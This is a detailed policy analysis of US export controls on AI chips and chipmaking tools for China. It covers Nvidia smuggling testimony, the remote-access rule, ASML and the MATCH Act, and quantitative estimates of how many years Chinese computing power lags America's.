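Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement of the smuggling. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he blamed a supply chain in which other companies build the chips into computers and resell them,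 so the smuggling happens several customers away from Nvidia.

Senators focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Huang said Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look inside all its boxes. Computers often stay boxed for weeks or months before installation, so counting running machines cannot show whether any have been taken elsewhere. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but was still investigating.

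The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Singapore has looked into possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia.

Huang's admission is strong evidence that smuggling happens, because it was against his company's interest. But neither The Korea Times nor Mollman reports an estimate of how many chips reached China. Megaspeed's purchases can't be used as one, because the company also rented out computing power in Southeast Asia.

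The effect of smuggling on China's chip supply depends on its scale. At $30,000 a chip, each $1 billion of smuggled H200s would add about 33,000 H100e to China's stock, or nearly 4% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Smugglers would have to bring in about $26 billion worth to match Huawei's whole output. Newer Nvidia chips offer more computing power for the money, so the amount needed could be lower, although smugglers also charge more.

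Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence that helps locate its chips. Two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add controls on chip exports.

### Computing power rented abroad

A Chinese company can also train its models on Nvidia chips in another country and bring only the results back to China. Until November 2026, American rules were widely understood to allow this. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

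Some Chinese companies may have bought the chips for their overseas subsidiaries. This became easier in May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide access to AI chips. A year later, the Commerce Department issued guidance saying that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries had also needed licences since 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Nobody knows how many chips the companies had bought by then. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using those chips, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

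The rental business seems to be large. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips. An export lawyer told the outlet that the training may have taken place in data centres outside China.

A new American rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said it would stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries. The rule has two main parts, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026):

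- **Data centres anywhere:** Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- **Five more countries:** Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

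"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100's TPP is about 15,800, so about 760 H100s would reach the threshold, as would about 220 B300s, or three of Nvidia's racks. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so it would far exceed the threshold. An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that work as one.

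Jefferies, an investment bank, estimates that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News. At $40,000 each, that would pay for 1.1 to 1.6 million B300s. This overstates the number of chips rented to Chinese companies, because Nvidia's revenue also includes networking equipment and some of the lost customers would not have served Chinese companies. But even a quarter as many B300s would have more 4-bit computing power than the roughly 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make in 2026, since a B300 is nearly seven times as fast as an Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic.

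Forecasts of Chinese chip production and estimates of the stock inside China both exclude this computing power. If the rule works, Chinese companies could lose a lot of computing power in 2027 even as production and the domestic stock keep rising. They would want more chips at home, but Huawei already can't meet demand. Beijing might then find it harder to keep the H200s in Hong Kong.

### ASML machines and servicing

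Chinese chip factories still depend on ASML's lithography machines. Dutch and American restrictions have blocked many of its more advanced DUV machines and limited which Chinese factories can import others. The NXT:1980Di is still available under Dutch licences, according to AI Futures Project, although companies such as SMIC can no longer get new immersion machines for advanced production. Because the NXT:1980Di can make 7 nm chips, the effectiveness of the controls depends heavily on which factories use it. Even a new machine that stays in a factory for older chips could free another machine for advanced work.

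The machines also need spare parts and technicians, so a ban on servicing would affect even those that China bought before the latest restrictions. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC will be able to start 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026. Assuming its lithography machines run 90% of the time at that output, a parts shortage that cut this to 70% would reduce output by about 13,000 wafers a month. That is nearly half of what 20 Chinese immersion machines could support on the optimistic assumptions used earlier.

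Imported machines also help Chinese toolmakers, who can take them apart and copy them. Copying matters most for EUV, because ASML's contracts bar its main suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else.

### What the MATCH Act would close

The MATCH Act is a bipartisan American bill that would press the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment. The controls would cover immersion DUV machines and support for those already in China, and allies would have 150 days to comply, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). If they refused, Washington could impose the controls itself.

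The bill had not become law by early December. Its supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, and negotiations continued, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the proposed law "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner also objected, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales this year. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) says up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

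AI Futures Project argues that without good enough domestic DUV machines, China can expand 7 nm production only through imports that the Dutch government controls. The act would end those imports, and SMIC would have to grow with the machines it already has and any that Aishengna can deliver. Growth probably wouldn't stop at once. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to add 20,000 wafers a month in 2027. Six ASML machines would be enough for that increase if each exposed 250 wafers an hour, ran 70% of the time and had to expose each wafer 35 times. SMIC may already have them, since its co-chief executive has said it bought some key equipment early and was waiting for other tools.

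CXMT could keep expanding its HBM production even if its total capacity stopped growing. SemiAnalysis expects it to start 100,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2028, which is only 29% of its forecast total capacity at the end of 2026. CXMT would have to make less ordinary DRAM and get enough stacking machines, but it would not need more lithography machines. The ban on servicing is therefore a bigger threat to CXMT's HBM than the ban on new machines.

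The MATCH Act's 150-day period for allies could also set off a buying rush like the one for Samsung's memory chips in December 2024. Chinese factories could use the time to stock up on machines and parts, unless the Dutch government refused the export licences. If the act became law at the end of December 2026 and the period began immediately, it would end around the end of May 2027.

### Does denial speed up self-sufficiency?

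Nvidia and ASML both argue that export controls help their Chinese competitors. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News. The argument is plausible, though both companies want to keep their sales. When customers can't buy Nvidia's chips, more of them buy from Huawei, funding its next designs, and their programmers improve its software. A factory that can't buy from ASML also has a reason to spend months getting a worse Chinese machine to work.

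The history of Chinese lithography partly supports this argument. SMEE sold few machines during the two decades when Chinese factories could buy from ASML, while the younger companies Yuliangsheng and Aishengna each had immersion machines in Chinese factories within about three years. The controls can't explain all of this progress, because these companies also had experienced engineers and imported parts. But AI Futures Project reports that the controls also led Chinese chipmakers to buy many more domestic etching, deposition and cleaning tools.

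The argument is much weaker for AI chips. McGuire points out that China can't make enough Ascends to meet demand, even under optimistic production assumptions. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, a ban on Nvidia's chips may raise Huawei's prices, but Huawei can't increase output until SMIC and CXMT supply more dies and memory. The extra revenue is also small. The sales that Bernstein expected Chinese suppliers to gain from the H20 ban in 2025 equal about 3% of the capital in the latest phase of China's main chip fund.

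Beijing was also seeking self-sufficiency when it released its Made in China 2025 plan, seven years before Washington restricted AI chips. McGuire had thought China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips, but Beijing has since kept out most of the more powerful H200s that Washington approved. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia, and its response to the H200 makes that explanation more convincing. Beijing evidently thinks that Huawei benefits from a protected market, but it can block foreign chips itself, without US export controls.

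Sales and investment before and after each rule could help settle the dispute, if the comparison allows for production time. By IDC's counts, Huawei shipped just over 300,000 AI chips in the first half of 2025 and about 500,000 in the second. JP Morgan estimates that a new wafer takes eight months to become a finished chip, so wafers that SMIC started because of the H20 ban of April to July could not have reached customers before December. Most of the increase must therefore have come from production already under way or from stockpiled parts. Better evidence that a rule had increased production would be a jump in Huawei's orders for wafers and machines soon after the rule, followed by a jump in shipments at least eight months later.

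McGuire says American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, mainly because China lacks chips. If he is right, Chinese spending should rise sharply whenever foreign chips become available. Export controls would then be shrinking the market for Chinese AI services while giving Huawei a larger share of it.

One could compare Chinese suppliers' market share in the types of chipmaking tools that export controls cover with their share in the types that the controls don't. If lost access to foreign tools is the main cause of Chinese suppliers' gains, their share should rise faster in the controlled types after each rule. A similar rise in both would point to Beijing's own policies, such as its quota for Chinese equipment in new factory capacity. Lithography complicates the comparison because it has faced some of the strictest controls and is also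 the hardest equipment to make.

Denying China foreign chipmaking tools can also make it self-sufficient in tools sooner while reducing the number of chips it makes in the meantime. Suppose that with continued access to ASML's machines, SMIC's advanced capacity would grow by 20,000 wafers a month each year, from 80,000 in 2027 to 200,000 in 2033. Suppose also that a ban would hold capacity at 80,000 through 2030 but lead to good Chinese machines two years sooner, and that capacity would then grow by 40,000 a year. Under the ban, SMIC would still reach 200,000 in 2033 by adding Chinese machines, but it would make 20% fewer wafers from 2028 to 2033.

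## How many years behind the forecasts put Chinese computing power

In 2026 Huawei will make about as much AI computing power as Nvidia made in the year to mid-November 2023, so its annual output is about three years behind Nvidia's. The lag was shorter in 2025. If export controls continue, the lag will probably be four to seven years in 2030, depending mainly on whether China can still buy chipmaking machines.

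"Years behind" can refer to the quality of the chips, the amount of computing power made each year or the amount already installed, and the answers differ:

| Lag | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chip quality | years since Nvidia's best chip was as good as Huawei's is now | 3 to 4 years |
| Annual output | years since Nvidia made as much in a year as Huawei does now | about 3 years |
| Installed stock | years since the United States had as much computing power as China has now | about 1.7 years at the end of 2025 |

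### Chip quality

The number of doublings in a speed gap, multiplied by the time Nvidia takes to double its chips' speed, gives the gap in years. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. The B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, a gap of about 2.75 doublings, or 3.9 years. In 8-bit arithmetic it is five times as fast, a gap of 3.3 years.

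The gap in memory bandwidth also amounts to more than three years of Nvidia's progress. The B300 has only twice the bandwidth of the 950DT, but Nvidia's bandwidth has doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that recent changes to export policy could shrink the gap between Nvidia's best chip and the best one it may sell to China from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. At Nvidia's past pace of improvement, the chips China can legally buy would then be 2.6 years behind instead of 6.5.

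### Annual output

If Nvidia's output grows by a factor of g every year, then t years ago it was smaller by a factor of gᵗ. Huawei's output lag is the t for which gᵗ equals R, the ratio of Nvidia's present output to Huawei's:

output lag = ln R ÷ ln g

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will produce computing power equivalent to 23 million H100 chips and Huawei 0.88 million, a ratio of about 26. It expects Nvidia's output to reach nearly 100 million in 2028, which means growing about 2.1-fold a year. At that growth rate, a 26-fold gap is a lag of about 4.4 years (ln 26 ÷ ln 2.1).

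For 2026 that answer is too high. The lag depends on how fast Nvidia grew in the past, and it grew much faster than 2.1 times a year. Adding up quarterly sales estimates from Epoch AI gives the figures up to 2025:

| Year | Nvidia, million H100e | Huawei, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.27 | – |
| 2023 | 1.10 | – |
| 2024 | 3.3 | 0.18 |
| 2025 | about 8.5 | 0.53 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 23 | 0.88 |

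(The data for Nvidia stop on 26 October 2025. The figure for that year assumes that sales continued at October's pace.)

Nvidia's output grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year from 2023 to 2026, and with that value of g the formula gives a lag of 3.2 years. The quarterly figures give a lag of 3.1 years, because Nvidia's twelve-month output first reached 0.88 million H100e in about mid-November 2023, that long before the end of 2026. The same method gives a lag of 2.4 years for 2025, so Huawei's output has fallen about eight months further behind in a year, even though it grew by two-thirds.

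Fairly large errors in these figures would not change the lag much. Epoch AI checked its sales model against Nvidia's statements and found that the model undercounted Blackwell chips by about 15%. But when the leader grows by a factor of 2.8 a year, a 20% error in either company's output changes the lag by only about two months.

The estimate of 4.4 years is a better guide to the end of the decade, when Nvidia's slower growth will be in the past. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, which is less than Nvidia makes in 2026 and puts Huawei 4.2 to 4.7 years behind. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100e in 2028, which would put it about five years behind.

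### The time needed to catch up

A lag of three years does not mean that Huawei will catch up in three years, since Nvidia keeps growing. If Chinese output grows by a factor of gC a year and American output by gU, the ratio between them shrinks by gC/gU each year:

catch-up time = ln R ÷ ln(gC/gU)

Starting from a ratio of 26, the results are:

| | American output grows 2.1 times a year | American output grows 1.4 times a year |
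|---|---|---|
| Chinese output grows 2 times a year | never | 9 years |
| Chinese output grows 2.5 times a year | 19 years | 6 years |
| Chinese output grows 3 times a year | 9 years | 4 years |

Huawei's record doesn't support the bottom row. Its output roughly tripled in 2025, when the company could use Taiwanese dies and Korean memory, but Epoch AI expects growth of only 1.7 times in 2026. Even the optimistic case for 2030 requires growth of 1.9 to 2.1 times a year, about the same as Nvidia's.

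Output from Chinese HBM alone could grow almost threefold a year until 2028, but it starts from a ratio of nearly 200 instead of 26. At the rate Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall, catching up would take more than 15 years.

### What could slow American growth

A slowdown in the United States would help Huawei's relative position as much as faster growth in China would. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Signs of further slowing are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

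Output growth would most plausibly slow to 1.4 times a year if American companies stopped increasing their spending on chips. The trends that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured imply that Nvidia's chips get 62% faster and 15% more expensive each year, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much speed as it did the year before. To sustain growth of 2.1 times a year, the companies have to spend almost 50% more every year.

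They may not be able to do that for long. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest cloud companies' capital spending was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then need savings or outside finance to expand. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so the whole market could slow if a few companies changed their minds. This would affect Huawei less, because it already has more orders than it can fill.

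Electricity is also a constraint, but probably a weaker one. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* (2026), an essay from a technology research firm, estimates that a new grid connection takes five to seven years in the main American AI regions, while China has built power capacity ahead of demand. The firm still expects the power of AI data centres worldwide to grow from 13.2 gigawatts in 2025 to 46.5 gigawatts in 2030, or 29% a year. If speed per watt keeps rising by about 55% a year, as trends in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data suggest, the installed stock of computing power could still double every year.

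A memory shortage would be harder to see in these figures. Nvidia could respond by putting less memory on each chip, as it is considering for Rubin Ultra. Its output in H100e might then barely slow, even though each chip would be less useful for running large models.

### From companies to countries

The gap between the two countries widens when other chip designers are included. By the same quarterly estimates, Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips together had 55% as much computing power as Nvidia's in the first three quarters of 2025. Other Chinese designers' chips had only about 23% as much as Huawei's that year. If those proportions hold in 2026, the ratio of American to Chinese designers' computing power would be about 33, compared with 26 for Nvidia and Huawei alone.

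The lag hardly changes, though. Chinese designers would make about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, and Nvidia and Google together passed that level in the year to mid-November 2023, again about three years earlier. AMD and Amazon are missing from the 2023 data, so the true lag is slightly longer. American output is still accelerating. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice the previous quarter's total and more than twice what Huawei is expected to make all year.

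China's installed stock is closer to America's than its output is, because more than half of it came from abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. Adding the other sources gives a similar result:

| Source of China's stock at the end of 2025 | H100e |
|---|---|
| Huawei chips made in 2024 and 2025 | 710,000 |
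| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Chips that Nvidia designed for China and sold legally | 380,000 |
| Other Chinese designers | about 180,000 |
| Total | about 1.9 million |

ChinaTalk gives a higher total of 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of about 20 million worldwide. Its estimate is higher partly because it includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

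Customs records suggest that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10% to China, so the American stock is about seven times as large. If the American share was 72% throughout, the United States reached China's end-of-2025 stock of 1.9 million H100e in about April 2024. That puts China 1.7 years behind, or 1.4 years using ChinaTalk's figure.

This lag is growing too. In 2026 China will add about 1.1 million H100e of its own chips and perhaps 80,000 H200s, bringing its total to about 3.1 million H100e. The United States had that much in August 2024, so the lag at the end of 2026 will be about 2.4 years. If smugglers brought in another 660,000 H100e during the year, the lag would be 2.2 years.

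Individual data centres fit this estimate. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 7% as much as the largest American site. By Epoch AI's count, the world's largest site at the time had 80,000 in August 2024, so Horinger is just over two years behind. It should reach 141,000 in early 2028, about three years after the world's largest site passed that level in February 2025.

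Unlike forecasts in which China's share shrinks, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that it will rise from 11% now to about 15% in 2031, in line with unpublished work by AI Futures Project. The forecast measures computing power in gigawatts, which makes China's share look larger because Chinese chips do less computing per watt. An Ascend 910C is rated at 700 watts and counts as about 0.8 H100e, while a B300 is rated at twice the power and counts as 2.5. China could therefore gain share in gigawatts while losing it in H100e.

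### Three scenarios

How export controls affect these lags depends on what the controls block. The scenarios below start from Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, which assumes 600,000 Chinese HBM wafers a month. They scale Huawei's output with memory supply and compare it with Nvidia's past output.

| Scenario | Chinese HBM wafers a month, end of 2030 | Huawei's output in 2030 | Output lag |
|---|---|---|---|
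| Chips denied, tools sold | 300,000–600,000 | 6–18 million H100e | 4 to 5½ years in 2030 |
| Chips, memory and tools denied | 50,000–100,000 | 1–3 million H100e | 6 to 7 years in 2030 |
| Early Chinese EUV | 300,000–600,000 | 6–18 million H100e | 4 to 5½ years in 2030, 3 to 4 in 2035 |

The United States keeps its best AI chips out of China, but Chinese factories can still buy ASML's immersion lithography machines and have them serviced. The low end of the range assumes that only CXMT expands its HBM production as analysts expect, while the high end assumes that other Chinese memory makers add the same amount again. SMIC also has to keep growing, or China would run short of logic dies instead of memory.

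In the scenario where China is denied chips, memory and tools, the United States and its allies adopt controls like those in the MATCH Act in 2027, and the supply of smuggled memory ends. CXMT could still reach 100,000 HBM wafers a month by converting lines that now make ordinary DRAM. The lower estimate of 50,000 allows for machines breaking down because nobody can service them. Huawei could partly compensate by making more chips like the Ascend 950PR, which uses slower memory, but those chips would be poor at generating text.

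In the **early Chinese EUV** scenario, Chinese factories start using domestic EUV machines on a large scale in 2033, at least four years earlier than AI Futures Project expects. This doesn't change the lag in 2030. The estimates for 2035 assume that Huawei makes 15 million H100e in 2030, matches Nvidia's growth rate until 2033 and then triples its output every year. If Nvidia's output keeps growing 2.1 times a year, the lag falls to 3.6 years in 2035 and Huawei catches up in about 2042. If Nvidia's growth slows to 1.4 times a year after 2028, the lag in 2035 is 3.1 years and Huawei catches up in about 2036.

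Without EUV, and with Huawei only keeping pace, the lag in 2035 would be 4.6 years with fast American growth and 7.3 years with slow growth. Slow growth would leave Nvidia with a smaller lead over Huawei, a factor of 13 instead of 29, but the lag would be longer because Nvidia would have taken more years to grow by that factor.

Denying China tools and memory adds roughly two years to the lag in 2030, based on a comparison of the first two scenarios. The uncertainty is large because the wafer figures for 2030 are little more than extrapolations and Huawei may not deliver the chip that Epoch AI assumes.

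Denying finished chips has a faster effect. If China had received 3 million H200s in 2026, as in McGuire's scenario, its supply of new computing power would have been about 4.1 million H100e, a level Nvidia's output reached in early 2025. That would have cut the lag in new supply from 3.1 years to 1.8. McGuire's own estimate of at least two to three years compares China's supply with its later domestic output, not with American output.

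### Will the gap last?

McGuire considers it "virtually impossible" for Huawei to close the gap with Nvidia and expects the American advantage to grow. McGuire cites Goldman Sachs projections that American cloud companies will outspend their Chinese rivals nine to one in 2027, up from seven to one. Epoch AI thinks Huawei may eventually catch up, but probably not by 2030.

Futurum argues that export controls will stop holding back Chinese AI in about 2028. It calls this point "escape velocity" and expects China to reach it in memory and AI chips by 2028 and in software by 2030. Nvidia's Jensen Huang makes a related historical argument that American policies helped drive the US telecommunications industry out of most of the world.

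This disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Futurum expects China to come within one generation of the older Nvidia chips already in use, not to match Nvidia's newest ones. China could reach that standard while its output was still five years behind. Controls could still have an effect in that case, because a country can have good enough chips but far too few of them.

Futurum's dates also look early. Its May 2026 essay forecast that CXMT would ship memory equivalent to HBM3E that year and HBM4 in 2027, but in late October CXMT was still only preparing limited production of HBM3E. Futurum also puts Huawei's AI chip revenue at $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the $7.5 billion that Huawei reportedly earned from these chips in the whole year. Much of the growth the essay extrapolates came from Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. According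 to the essay, a multilateral ban that included immersion machines could push its dates past 2030, and the MATCH Act proposes something close to such a ban.

Chip industry leaders have lost ground before. ASML overtook Nikon and Canon, and Google's output of AI chips rose from 18% of Nvidia's in 2023 to 31% in the first three quarters of 2025. But these companies could buy the best parts in the world. AMD also has access to TSMC's factories and Korean memory, and its fastest chip of 2025 matches the B300 in 8-bit speed, yet its output in those three quarters was only 8% of Nvidia's. Huawei has to close a similar gap in volume with slower chips and worse suppliers, so history gives little reason to expect it to catch up within a few years. It gives more reason to doubt forecasts that the gap will last into the 2040s, by which time China could have its own EUV machines.

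### Computing power and AI capability

Chinese AI models lag much less than Chinese chips do. On Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, they have trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, likewise rates China as level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models but well behind them in chips and cloud computing.

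One reason is that a country can train a very good model without having the most computing power. A leading training run takes tens of thousands of chips, and China has the equivalent of about 3 million H100s, plus what its companies rent abroad. Developers can also learn from published research and find ways to do more with the same hardware. McGuire notes that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, a developer three years behind would have 74 times less computing power, while one seven months behind would have 2.3 times less. Chinese developers must therefore be using their computing power very efficiently, or have better access to foreign chips than the national totals suggest.

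H100e figures also leave out improvements in memory and in the links between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6 times. Counting memory and links would probably favour Nvidia, which is improving both faster than Huawei can.

Total computing power matters more once a model exists. It determines how many people can use the model, how many copies can work at once and how many experiments its developers can run for the next one. If AI systems take over much of AI research in the next few years, the country with more computing power then could run more of them, and a lead of a few months in models might grow quickly. In that case, China's lag in 2027 to 2030 would matter far more than whether it catches up in 2036 or 2042.

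The pace of AI progress therefore affects which controls matter most. IFP regards restrictions on AI chips as the best way to maximise the American lead in the short term, and attributes China's inability to produce chips at scale to controls on chipmaking equipment. Denying China this equipment might lead it to develop its own a few years sooner. That matters less if AI progress is fast, because the Chinese machines would still arrive too late to affect the outcome. If progress is slow, those few years could matter more than the two years that the controls add to China's lag in computing power in 2030.
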